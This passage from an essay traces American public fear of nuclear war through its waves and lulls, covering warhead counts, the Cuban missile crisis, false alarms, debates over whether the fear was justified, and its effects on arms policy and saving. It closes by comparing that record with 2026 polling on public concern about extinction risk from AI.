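The testing order of 2025 came closest to recreating the conditions that produced earlier waves. It was an American decision, the president announced it himself, and experts opposed it. In February 2026, only 13% of Americans told AP-NORC that resuming nuclear tests should be a high priority, while 52% gave it low priority or none. But the order was ambiguous and had not led to a known nuclear explosion, so Americans had nothing like the radioactive milk that worried them in the 1950s. A properly contained underground test would release little or no fallout, so it would not necessarily bring back the fear that filled Madison Square Garden. Psychologists can offer little guidance on whether a test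 would lead people to protest for other reasons, since only nine of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues found had studied activists.

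## Whether public fear followed the danger

Whether Americans should have been more afraid during the lulls depends on how likely a nuclear war was at the time and how much harm it would have done. Researchers can get a rough idea of the harm from warhead counts, which are fairly good, but nobody has found a reliable way to measure the likelihood.

### Warheads during the waves and the lulls

The world's arsenals grew through the second wave, the long lull after 1963 and most of the third wave. They shrank only after that, when public concern was also falling sharply.

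| Year | State of public concern | American warheads | Soviet or Russian warheads | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Lull in protest, but high expectation of war | 299 | 5 | 304 |
| 1960 | Second wave | 18,638 | 1,605 | 20,300 |
| 1965 | Lull | 31,139 | 6,129 | 37,700 |
| 1975 | Lull | 27,519 | 19,055 | 47,400 |
| 1980 | Start of the third wave | 24,104 | 30,062 | 55,100 |
| 1985 | Third wave fading | 23,368 | 39,197 | 63,600 |
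| 2000 | Lull | 10,577 | 21,500 | 33,000 |
| Start of 2026 | High expectation of war, little protest | 3,700 | 4,400 | 9,745 |

The American figures up to 2000 are official, the Soviet figures are outside estimates, and the earlier world totals are sums of the national figures. The last row comes from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), whose estimates have since been updated to 2026. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* gives a higher world peak, about 70,300 in 1986, probably because it includes retired weapons that had not yet been dismantled. Including such weapons, the 2026 total is 12,187.

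The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, in the middle of the lull, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). It still held 27,552 in 1969, when only 2% of Americans named nuclear war as one of the country's main problems. By 1982, when protesters filled Central Park, it had fallen to 22,886.

But Americans had more reason to fear Soviet warheads than their own. The United States was six to ten years ahead in numbers during the buildup, according to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), so the Soviet Union was still catching up when Americans stopped paying attention. The Soviet arsenal tripled between 1965 and 1975, which is better evidence than the American peak that fear did not rise and fall with the number of weapons.

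The number of warheads is only one measure of an arsenal. The total explosive power of the American stockpile peaked around 1960 (U.S. Department of Energy, 1993), so by that measure the peak did coincide with a wave of fear. But later weapons were more accurate, and Boyer notes that a single missile could eventually carry up to sixteen separately aimed warheads.

Public fear did not follow the cuts in warheads either. Expectation of war had already dropped sharply by 1989, when the United States still had 22,217 warheads. The stockpile halved between 1990 and 1994, after the public had largely lost interest.

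### The argument that people were right to relax

In his 1984 article, Boyer writes that there was "so little objective basis for nuclear complacency" during the lull, but two pages later he grants that the thaw after 1963 gave people some reason to be less afraid. He doesn't develop this second point, although there is a good argument for it.

The danger of nuclear war depends partly on how likely anyone is to use the warheads. The superpowers repeatedly confronted each other over Berlin and then Cuba from 1958 to 1962, but avoided anything comparable for most of the following decade. Both also acquired missiles and submarines that could survive a surprise attack. Scouras notes in *Framing the Questions* that this left neither side much to gain by striking first.

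A war in 1962 would already have been catastrophic, so additional warheads may have mattered less than better relations did. To use invented figures, if larger arsenals doubled the number of people a war would kill, but the thaw cut the yearly chance of war from 2% to 0.5%, the expected number of deaths per year would have halved. People could therefore reasonably have worried less while the stockpiles grew. Even the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose editor complained of the public's loss of interest, moved its Doomsday Clock back to twelve minutes to midnight in 1963.

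The argument that public fear did not follow the danger is strongest for the mid-1960s. In the five years after the test ban, the United States conducted more nuclear tests than in the five years before it. The arms control specialist Bernard Feld called the treaty "an arms-control disaster". Accurate missiles with several warheads also began to undermine the assurance that neither side could gain by striking first. The superpowers had at least one dangerous confrontation during the lull, over the Yom Kippur War of 1973. In *Dismissing Doomsday*, DeGroot writes that the war is among the usual answers when he asks his history students when the world came closest to nuclear war.

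The thaw was also a reason to fear nuclear war less, but not to almost stop thinking about it. Even if the danger had fallen by three-quarters, it could still have been among the worst the country faced.

### Two Illinois towns during the missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis is the best chance to compare the public's reaction with a danger that almost everyone agrees was serious. In March 1962 the National Opinion Research Center interviewed people in four small Illinois communities for a study of happiness. When the crisis came, it returned to the most and least prosperous of the four and, between October 27 and November 4, interviewed 547 of the original 1,126 people again. Smith reports the results.

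| Measure, for the previous week | Spring 1962 | During or just after the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Thought about the atomic bomb or fallout | 27% | 65% |
| Thought about their health | 67% | 52% |
| Thought about death | 37% | 29% |
| Felt depressed or very unhappy | 30% | 29% |
| Felt nervous or tense | 51% | 54% |
| Average score for negative feelings (0 to 24) | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Average score for positive feelings (0 to 12) | 4.5 | 3.8 |
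| Average score for physical and nervous symptoms (0 to 24) | 3.5 | 3.9 |

People's attention followed the danger closely. The share who had thought about the bomb more than doubled, and 93% had thought about the world situation. They thought less about money, health and growing old. But their distress barely increased. They enjoyed themselves less than in the spring, yet slightly more of them called themselves very happy. However, 21% of those who answered a question about drinking said they had drunk more than usual, while 4% said they had drunk less.

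Most people carried on as usual during the Cuban missile crisis. Only 36% of those surveyed said the week had been different from most, and fewer than a third of that group gave Cuba as the reason. About 12% had changed their activities because of the crisis. Asked what had bothered them most that week, 41% named Cuba, but fewer than 3% mentioned surviving a war.

This is very different from the usual picture of a country close to panic. A Harvard professor remembered students who were "literally scared for their lives", and a University of Michigan student reported feeling "numb, afraid, and helpless". One man recalled his parents moving his bed into their room because it might be their last night alive together. These accounts may be accurate but atypical, since people are more likely to record and repeat a memorable fear than an ordinary week at work.

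However, the Illinois results come from two small towns and can't show how the whole country felt. People in New York or Washington had more reason to expect a bomb. More than half of the original group did not take part the second time, and they may have reacted differently from those who did.

The survey's timing is a bigger problem. Kennedy announced the missiles on October 22, and the governments reached a settlement on October 28, the day after the interviews began. Someone interviewed on November 4 was describing the week after the settlement. More than half of respondents said they were less worried than when they first heard the news, so the survey probably missed the worst of the fear. Smith thinks fear of war peaked nationally in the last week of October, but no national survey measured the peak.

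### Why surviving the crisis lowered fear

The crisis left many people feeling safer. In the Illinois study, 45% said that events in Cuba had reduced the chances of war with the Soviet Union, and 28% said they had increased them. In December 1962, 61% of Americans told Gallup that a peaceful settlement with the Soviet Union was possible, up from 53% in January. By the following April, expectation of war in Gallup's polls was near its lowest level of the period.

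Smith's explanation is that people saw the outcome as an American victory. For the only time between 1960 and 1980, more Americans expected Soviet power to decline in the coming year than expected it to grow. They had also just watched both governments step back from war, which was evidence that both would do so again.

But the Cuban missile crisis was also evidence of danger, because it showed how quickly the superpowers could come close to war. Kennedy later said that during the crisis he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote 26 years later that the chance of nuclear war had been at most one in a hundred. Scouras thinks either estimate can be defended.

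Suppose someone had found a 1% chance of war and a 40% chance equally believable before the crisis, so that their average estimate was about 20%. A peaceful outcome should make them favor the lower figure, but only moderately, since even a 40% chance of war leaves a 60% chance of peace. Their estimate for a similar crisis should fall to about 16%. People could reasonably have felt much safer only if they also thought such crises would become rarer. That was plausible in 1963, when the two governments were starting to cooperate.

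The public also judged the crisis without some of the most alarming evidence. In 2002 it emerged that Soviet submarine captain Valentin Savitsky had reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges to force him to the surface. Launching it required the consent of three officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded Savitsky to surface instead. Kennedy and Bundy did not know about the incident when they made their estimates.

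### Alarms that few people knew about

The public could not fear dangers that governments kept secret. On November 9, 1979, the American early-warning system wrongly reported an imminent Soviet attack. According to Kimball (2019), American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the "doomsday plane", an airborne command post, took off. The system malfunctioned three more times within months. At 3 a.m. on June 3, 1980, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by telephone that computers showed 2,200 incoming Soviet missiles.

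Three days later the computers produced nearly the same false information. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum, records that some bomber crews rushed to their aircraft and started the engines. The secretary of defense told Carter to be ready for another false alert but said that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). News of these failures reached the press, and Soviet diplomats reacted to them, but many of the details came out only when the government declassified the documents.

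A similar failure on the Soviet side stayed secret until the 1990s. In September 1983 a satellite system indicated that American missiles were heading for the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

That November NATO practiced the procedures for a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Many historians believe Soviet leaders feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack and considered striking first. Taylor Downing, quoted in Live Science's *Able Archer* (2022), calls 1983 "a supremely dangerous year". Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, which draws on archives from the former Warsaw Pact countries. He found that Project RYaN, the intelligence program that had supposedly convinced Moscow an attack was coming, was far from ready at the time, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. His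 evidence makes it hard to accept that Soviet leaders considered striking first, but the false alarm in September was still dangerous.

Americans were also more worried that autumn, though apparently because of the Korean airliner. Their worry may still have been a reasonable guide to the danger. An officer is more likely to believe a false warning when relations are bad, so people who follow only the public quarrels between governments can be right about whether the risk is rising without knowing about any particular incident. Following those quarrels would not have helped them in early November 1979, when the American warning system failed before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had ended détente.

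### Mueller's case that the fear was overdrawn

Boyer and many of the people he quotes thought that public indifference was itself dangerous, because it left governments free to continue the arms race. By contrast, the political scientist John Mueller (2009) argues in *Atomic Obsession* that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history, have wasted a great deal of money and are beyond the reach of terrorists.

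In *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, Mueller (2018) begins his argument with failed predictions. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would explode within ten years. That same year, Kennedy predicted that as many as twenty countries might soon have the bomb. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably toward nuclear war. Since none of this happened, Mueller concludes that either "we are the luckiest people in history" or people have exaggerated the risks.

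He also argues that war did not come because Soviet leaders, after two world wars, had no wish to start a third and never seriously considered attacking western Europe. He cites George Kennan, who wrote in 1987 that Soviet leaders would not have launched such an attack even without nuclear weapons to deter them. Kennan had also compared the arms race to lemmings heading for the sea, so he evidently thought the weapons were a greater danger than Soviet intentions.

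This shows the main weakness in Mueller's case. Even if Soviet leaders did not want a war, a false warning or a frightened submarine captain could have started one. Scouras argues that accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms were more likely than any deliberate plan to lead to the use of nuclear weapons. Mueller accepts that disasters were possible and that a healthy respect for the danger led to safer practices. Some of the fear may therefore have helped prevent such disasters, whose absence he cites as evidence that the fear was excessive.

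Mueller's calculation about terrorism is also uncertain, because it depends almost entirely on odds that nobody knows. As DeGroot explains, Mueller divides the building and use of a terrorist bomb into twenty tasks and gives the terrorists an even chance at each, which he considers generous. Their chance of completing all twenty is then less than one in a million. But if a capable group had a 90% chance at each task, it would succeed about 12% of the time.

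Mueller's argument that nuclear fear has done harm is more persuasive. He estimates that the United States spent $5 trillion to $10 trillion on its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War, and he blames fear of an Iraqi bomb for the 2003 invasion. But these are mainly criticisms of officials and experts, and they do not show that ordinary Americans, most of whom seldom thought about nuclear war, were too afraid of it.

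### What eighty years without nuclear war can prove

Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and exaggerated risk leaves out the possibility of a serious risk and ordinary luck. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one is easy to calculate:

- With a risk of 0.1% a year, it is 92%.
- With a risk of 1% a year, it is 45%.
- With a risk of 2% a year, it is 20%.
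- With a risk of 5% a year, it is less than 2%.

The peaceful record is therefore good evidence against Snow's certainty and against a constant risk as high as 5% a year. It is little help in distinguishing a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, but even 1% a year would make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century, which most people would consider intolerable. The risk must also have varied, so a few very dangerous weeks could have accounted for most of it.

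In reply to Mueller, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald compared relying on nuclear weapons to playing Russian roulette. Near misses do not settle how great the danger was, because each one shows that one safeguard failed and another worked, and historians rarely know how close the last safeguard came to failing.

Experts disagree too much to provide a standard for judging the public. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 of them to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with an average of 29%. Scouras criticizes the survey's methods and also cites the engineer Martin Hellman, who estimated a 0.2% to 1% chance per year that a crisis like the one over Cuba will lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

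Public opinion in the early 1980s looks reasonable compared with Hellman's range. People in Pittsburgh gave a one-in-three lifetime chance, which works out at about 1% a year, the top of his range. Such beliefs may have been somewhat too pessimistic, but they were hardly complacent. The better case for calling Americans apathetic is that they seldom thought about a danger they considered so large, and rarely did anything about it.

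### The Doomsday Clock

Since 1947, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used its clock to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. It first set the clock at seven minutes to midnight, then moved it to two minutes in 1953, after the first hydrogen bomb tests, and to seventeen in 1991, as the Cold War ended. These settings are the *Bulletin*'s judgments, so they are an imperfect measure of the danger to compare with polls.

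Scouras gives several reasons not to treat the Doomsday Clock as a measure of nuclear risk. The *Bulletin* has never defined the scale, so nobody can say whether five minutes to midnight means twice the risk of ten. The process for setting the clock is obscure, and the *Bulletin* may want to promote arms control or attract attention as well as describe the risk. The clock also changes too rarely to reflect a short crisis. It did not move during the Cuban missile crisis, which came during a period when its settings indicated declining danger.

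Scouras nevertheless thinks the clock has captured the broad trends in international politics. It is best understood as a record of one group of experts' views, which sometimes differed greatly from the public's. The experts were looking mainly at the weapons, while the public was probably following the news. The clock stayed at two minutes to midnight for most of the 1950s, while the share of Americans expecting a world war within five years fell to 19%.

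Recent settings of the Doomsday Clock are even harder to compare with earlier ones, because since 2007 the clock has also covered climate change and dangers from the life sciences. According to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States*, it stood at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever, but that does not mean nuclear war was more likely than in 1953.

Other evidence suggests that the nuclear danger has grown. The number of warheads available for use rose for the ninth year in a row in 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), and the world total is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. New START expired in February 2026, although Russian officials said then that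 they would keep to its limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Kause and colleagues write that nuclear threats may now be comparable to those of the worst periods of the Cold War. Americans' expectation of nuclear war has also risen.

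## What the waves changed in policy and private life

People who feared nuclear war could reduce the danger only by changing what governments did. Wittner argues that protest around the world did this by pushing reluctant governments into arms control and helping to stop them from using the bomb. The rival explanation is that leaders signed treaties when they wanted to, when Moscow would agree, or when a treaty suited their military interests, and would have done much the same without the protests.

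Wittner's broadest claim is that public opposition to nuclear weapons helped keep governments from using them. Deterrence may explain why the superpowers did not attack each other, but not why nuclear powers accepted defeat by countries that had no bomb. In 1956 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, complained privately that the bomb had acquired a "bad name" that "seriously inhibits us from using it". McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy and Johnson, said that the reaction a nuclear attack would have caused abroad and, above all, at home did more to keep nuclear weapons out of Vietnam than fear of Soviet or Chinese retaliation did.

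But the Vietnam War took place during the long lull, so if public opinion restrained presidents then, it did so without a strong movement against the bomb. Graham reports that from the mid-1950s the public opposed using nuclear weapons unless the Soviet Union used them first. He attributes this mainly to the Korean War, which the United States fought without using nuclear weapons, and to growing awareness that the Soviets could retaliate. Because this belief did not depend on a wave of fear, it could restrain presidents in quiet years too, though the movements may have strengthened it.

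### The test ban of 1963

Officials in the 1950s felt pressure to stop nuclear testing. According to Wittner, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles conceded that the United States could not resist demands for arms limits without losing the goodwill of its allies and the support of many Americans. When weapons scientists urged Eisenhower to continue testing in 1957, he replied that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". The following year he complained that testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". A moratorium on testing began that autumn.

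These remarks are better evidence than memoirs because Eisenhower and Dulles made them while they were deciding what to do. But much of the pressure came from abroad. Dulles worried about the opinion of "peoples throughout the world", and Graham cites two scholars who concluded that foreign rather than American opinion changed the State Department's position. American groups such as SANE can take only part of the credit for the change.

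Other changes also favored a test ban. By 1957 the United States had shown that it could test large weapons underground, so it would lose less by giving up tests in the air. Lewis Strauss, a powerful opponent of a ban, left the Atomic Energy Commission in 1958. The same year, government scientists told Eisenhower that instruments could detect secret underground explosions, although later studies found that detection was much harder than they had thought.

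In November 1962 Kennedy asked Norman Cousins, SANE's cochairman, to convince Khrushchev that the president sincerely wanted a treaty. Cousins traveled between the two leaders and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new talks. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Linus Pauling the main credit for pushing the president toward the treaty. Cousins's mission is good evidence that he mattered personally, but it does not establish that the movement did, because he might have served as a trusted messenger without it.

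The timing of the treaty depended on Soviet leaders changing their minds after the Cuban missile crisis, so American protest cannot explain it. If the movement mattered, it did so earlier, by making American leaders keep offering a treaty they would otherwise have dropped. Eisenhower's remarks make this plausible.

The movement is harder to credit with the treaty's terms. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, says that a campaign based on the St. Louis baby-tooth survey played a major role in convincing Kennedy to sign. Fallout seems to have been a smaller concern for voters. In Graham's polls, only about 10% to 20% of the public gave it as a reason to stop testing or support a ban. The survey could have persuaded Kennedy himself, but no general alarm about fallout forced him to act. The treaty allowed underground tests largely because Moscow refused the inspections Washington wanted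 and because a private count in 1963 found a complete ban ten votes short in the Senate.

### When public opinion counted

Graham tested a common view among political scientists that public opinion has little effect on foreign policy. He compared more than 500 surveys with what the government did in four arms control initiatives: the postwar plan for international control, the test ban, the SALT I talks with the related dispute over antiballistic missiles, and SALT II. He divided each initiative into four stages: getting the issue onto the president's agenda, negotiation, ratification, and carrying out the agreement.

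He held that opinion had influenced policy only if the two matched, the opinion came first, and documents showed that officials knew about it and took it into account. He concluded that opinion influenced every stage, and that its influence depended partly on the size of the majority.

| Share of the public in favor | Effect on policy, according to Graham |
|---|---|
| Under 50% | Rarely influences decisions |
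| 50–59% | A popular president can ignore it, but gives opponents an opening |
| 60–69% | Influences policy even against powerful government agencies |
| 70–79% | Makes the government act and deters opponents |
| 80% or more | Sweeps opposition away |

It also mattered whether politicians understood that the public wanted a mutual halt to testing. Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic presidential candidate in 1956, proposed stopping large hydrogen bomb tests without making clear that the Soviets would have to stop too. Eisenhower, who had access to confidential State Department polls, attacked the idea as unilateral. After winning the election, he moved toward an agreement that would bind both sides.

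Kennedy was less well informed. He learned how popular a mutual ban was only after he had decided to seek a limited one, according to Graham, and then mainly from crowds' reactions to his speeches. Several advisers believed he came to regret not negotiating a complete ban. Better polling might have encouraged him to try, but he would still have needed support from ten more senators and a Soviet concession on inspections.

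Graham's documents are more convincing than his percentages. Four initiatives are too few to establish five levels of influence, and a change in a question's wording can easily move a poll result by ten points. Some of his examples also fit the levels badly. He says Eisenhower's moratorium went against majority opinion, yet by late 1959 most Americans wanted to continue it. He also says almost unanimous support forced Kennedy to resume testing in 1961, but the poll that put this support at 89% came after Kennedy had announced the decision, so some respondents may have been backing their president.

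Graham found that more people favored the antiballistic missile system than opposed it, but television coverage, lobbying and local protests gave many officials the impression that the public was against it. This supports Wittner's case, because if officials regularly mistake active citizens for the whole public, a protest movement can affect policy even when most people disagree with it or have not noticed it.

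### Reagan's turn to negotiation

On January 16, 1984, Reagan called for peace with the Soviet Union and a world without nuclear weapons. Maar sees this change as partly a response to the freeze campaign, which had worried the White House since 1982. In April 1982, the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote in a memo that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". An unsigned memo that December warned that the Catholic bishops' opposition to the arms race could lose Reagan votes in 1984, and suggested using abortion to divide them.

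But these memos are mostly about publicity and elections. They recommend ways to beat the movement or borrow its language rather than concessions to Moscow, so they are weak evidence that the movement changed arms policy.

The administration's need for money from Congress better explains how protest could have changed policy. Robert McFarlane, Clark's successor, told Wittner that winning funds for new weapons took political support, which required "an arms control policy worthy of the name". Congress eventually paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles the administration had wanted, partly because of protest and partly because the administration struggled to find a convincing way to protect them from attack.

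In 1981 allied governments in Europe, facing huge demonstrations, pressed Reagan to offer what became known as the zero option: the United States would not deploy its new missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner says that American and other NATO officials went along with the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted it years later, Secretary of State George Shultz thought that backing out would be "political dynamite". The offer, which was meant to calm protesters, became the basis of the 1987 treaty. This did not require Reagan to change his mind. The European movements deserve more of the credit than the American freeze campaign.

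Some historians think Reagan needed little persuading. Maar cites Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, who portray him as a sincere opponent of nuclear weapons, but objects that they neglect domestic politics. A remark Reagan made to Shultz in October 1983 partly supports both views. He said that if arms control "remains an issue", perhaps he should see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose "eliminating all nuclear weapons". The condition suggests that he was thinking about politics, but the proposal was probably his own idea, since it went far beyond the freeze campaign's demands and horrified Shultz. He may have disliked the weapons for years and still needed a political reason to act.

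The timing makes it hard to give protest most of the credit. By January 1984 the freeze campaign was already fading, while Reagan's military buildup was under way and his first new missiles were in Europe, so he could believe that he was negotiating from strength. He also faced an election within a year. The movement could have mattered only if Reagan expected to lose votes or weapons funding by seeming uninterested in arms control. McFarlane's account supports the idea that he was worried about funding. As for votes, Graham notes that the freeze movement withered once Reagan resumed talks, which suggests that negotiating was a good way to quiet his critics.

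Reagan's speech did not produce a treaty. A treaty required Gorbachev, who said his new thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of doctors, scientists and antiwar groups. Wittner points out that Gorbachev often met activists and frequently took their advice. The movement's largest effect may therefore have been in Moscow, although Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to end the arms race, and he risked nothing by praising the activists.

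Activists also won limits on nuclear testing after the wave of public fear had passed. In 1992 Congress halted American underground tests for nine months and required them to end by late 1996. Wittner credits disarmament groups and sympathetic members of Congress. Their task was easier than the freeze campaign's because the Soviet Union no longer existed.

### How fear and calm both helped the arms race

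Fear of nuclear war could also increase support for nuclear weapons. According to a history quoted by the Independent Institute, most Americans in 1947 were not ready for the cost of opposing the Soviet Union, and officials had to convince them that the country should spend more on defense. In 1950, after the Soviet bomb test, the public overwhelmingly supported building the hydrogen bomb. Chatham House cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence that greater attention to nuclear weapons can still make people view them more favorably.

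Reassurance could also help the arms race. The 1963 test ban treaty relieved the public, but the Kennedy administration won over the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising to increase underground testing and to stay ready to resume tests in the air. Graham adds that both the United States and the Soviet Union violated the treaty many times, but that its popularity left conservative critics little to gain by complaining.

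Missiles with several separately aimed warheads are a less clear case. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and SALT I limited launchers but not how many warheads each could carry. Some senators objected, but most of the public argument was about antiballistic missiles. People who had heard that the superpowers were limiting their weapons had little reason to ask how many warheads each missile carried.

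More public attention might not have stopped these missiles. The House voted for the ten-warhead MX just after endorsing a freeze. The calm of the early 1970s made the new missiles politically easier to approve, but the military had wanted them anyway.

### Fear of war and household saving

Few Americans built shelters or joined a peace group, but fear may have affected their private lives in less visible ways, such as how much they saved. According to a research proposal on Grantome, a database of grants, people who think nuclear war is likely would be expected to save less for their old age and their heirs. The proposal adds that Americans had unusually high expectations of nuclear war and one of the lowest saving rates in the industrialized world.

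The economist Joel Slemrod had already looked for this effect in national statistics. *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) found that the threat of war had a large effect on American private saving, but Slemrod did not consider his tests conclusive. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1990) compared nineteen wealthy countries in 1981–84. The private saving rate was about four percentage points lower where the share of people who thought a world war likely was ten points higher.

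This effect seems too large. The share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989. If the relationship between countries also held over time, American private saving should have risen by about nine percentage points, but it fell during the 1980s. Countries also differ in taxes, pensions and borrowing habits, and these differences are hard to allow for with only nineteen countries.

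*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* avoids this problem by comparing individual Americans. It uses telephone surveys from April and October 1990 that covered people's saving and how likely they thought a nuclear war was. Those who were more afraid were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. They also tended to report less favorable changes in their saving and to plan to save less in the future. These relationships remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

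The main difficulty is temperament, because a gloomy or impatient person might both expect a war and spend freely, without either causing the other. The psychological controls help only as far as the survey measured the right traits. The date makes this worse, because by 1990 most Americans no longer expected a nuclear war, and those who still did may have been unusually anxious people. The study also compared different people with each other. It would have been more convincing if it had followed the same people from 1983, when fear was high, to see whether they saved more as it faded.

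*Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) is better designed to separate the effect of a disaster from people's temperament. It compares Italian households hit by an earthquake with similar households elsewhere, and finds that saving fell among the victims. Temperament is unlikely to determine who is hit by an earthquake, so the difference is more likely to be an effect of the disaster. This is surprising because standard economic theory predicts that people facing more uncertainty will save more as a precaution. No such comparison was possible for the Cold War, because all Americans lived under the same threat. Living through an earthquake may also affect people differently from fearing a nuclear war.

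The same reasoning may apply to efforts to prevent a catastrophe, which also require sacrifices now for the sake of the future. In the mathematical model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), people who come to think human extinction more likely grow more impatient, and so less willing to pay to prevent it. Having children does not offset this risk as it offsets the risk of their own deaths, because extinction would kill the children too. Measures that people believe will work are an exception. Nobody has tested the model on Cold War behavior, but the exception fits Fiske's finding that antinuclear activists believed they could help prevent a war.

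## What the nuclear record implies for public concern about AI risk

Many of the people building artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that it could destroy humanity, much as some of the bomb's builders warned about nuclear war. In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a statement urging the world to take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war, according to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026).

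The 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" lists the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Public concern about nuclear war is a lower standard than the signers probably intended, because for most of the nuclear age Americans took nuclear war seriously when a pollster raised it and seldom mentioned it otherwise. Their opinions about AI in late 2026 look much the same.

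### Most Americans are concerned, but few bring it up

In late September 2026, 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The question was easy to say yes to because it covered only what AI could "potentially" do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey from the same week in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

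Fewer people think a catastrophe is likely. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted in late May and early June for the magazine *The Argument*, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. The two results may be compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 10% might call it a moderate risk but not likely.

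Hardly anyone names AI without prompting. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the closest category, the advancement of computers and technology, did not exceed 1% in any month from March to September 2026. Public concern about AI therefore looks more like nuclear concern in 1969, when 2% named nuclear war, than nuclear concern in December 1983, when 18% named something related to nuclear war.

Belief in catastrophe also seems to have little connection with political priorities. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's survey listed AI among their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2% thought extinction likely and did list AI. They made up roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, so that group was hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a leading issue. Jain's title unfairly concludes that the rest don't care. People could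 choose only two issues, and some may have been thinking of extinction in the distant future.

Gaps this large also appear on issues other than AI. The table compares Gallup's September results with an October AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

| Issue | Named it unprompted as the country's most important problem | Called it one of the most important issues in their vote |
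|---|---|---|
| The economy | 31% | 85% |
| Health care | 3% | 69% |
| War with Iran (Gallup: war in the Middle East) | 7% | 64% |
| AI (Gallup: advancement of computers and technology) | 1% | 35% |

The gap for health care is nearly as wide in relative terms, yet few people would conclude from it that Americans are in denial about their medical bills. The 1% figure shows that AI is not a leading political issue, but it doesn't show that people are suppressing a fear of it.

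### Has concern about AI already come in a wave?

Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable polls about AI are rare. Three useful series begin in 2021 or 2023, and they show conflicting trends.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 in the Pew Research Center's yearly results, then stayed between 50% and 52% through 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) instead shows that the share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose back to 39% in 2026.

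In the third series, which covers extinction, 46% of respondents told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned AI might end the human race. By the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found it rising again by June 2025. If the dip was real, concern fell while AI systems were becoming more powerful.

The little change in Pew's results may not reflect some of these shifts. Someone who stopped fearing extinction and started fearing for their job could have given Pew the same answer every year. Between 2024 and 2026, the concerned share also rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 but fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

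### Warnings from inside the companies

On September 8, 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives use milder words with the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the post had 24.1 million views within two days, and that researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

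These warnings resemble the atomic scientists' campaign and fit Meyer's theory of political opportunity, in which experts who are losing an argument inside an institution turn to the public. Coxon complained that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of its work (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'*).

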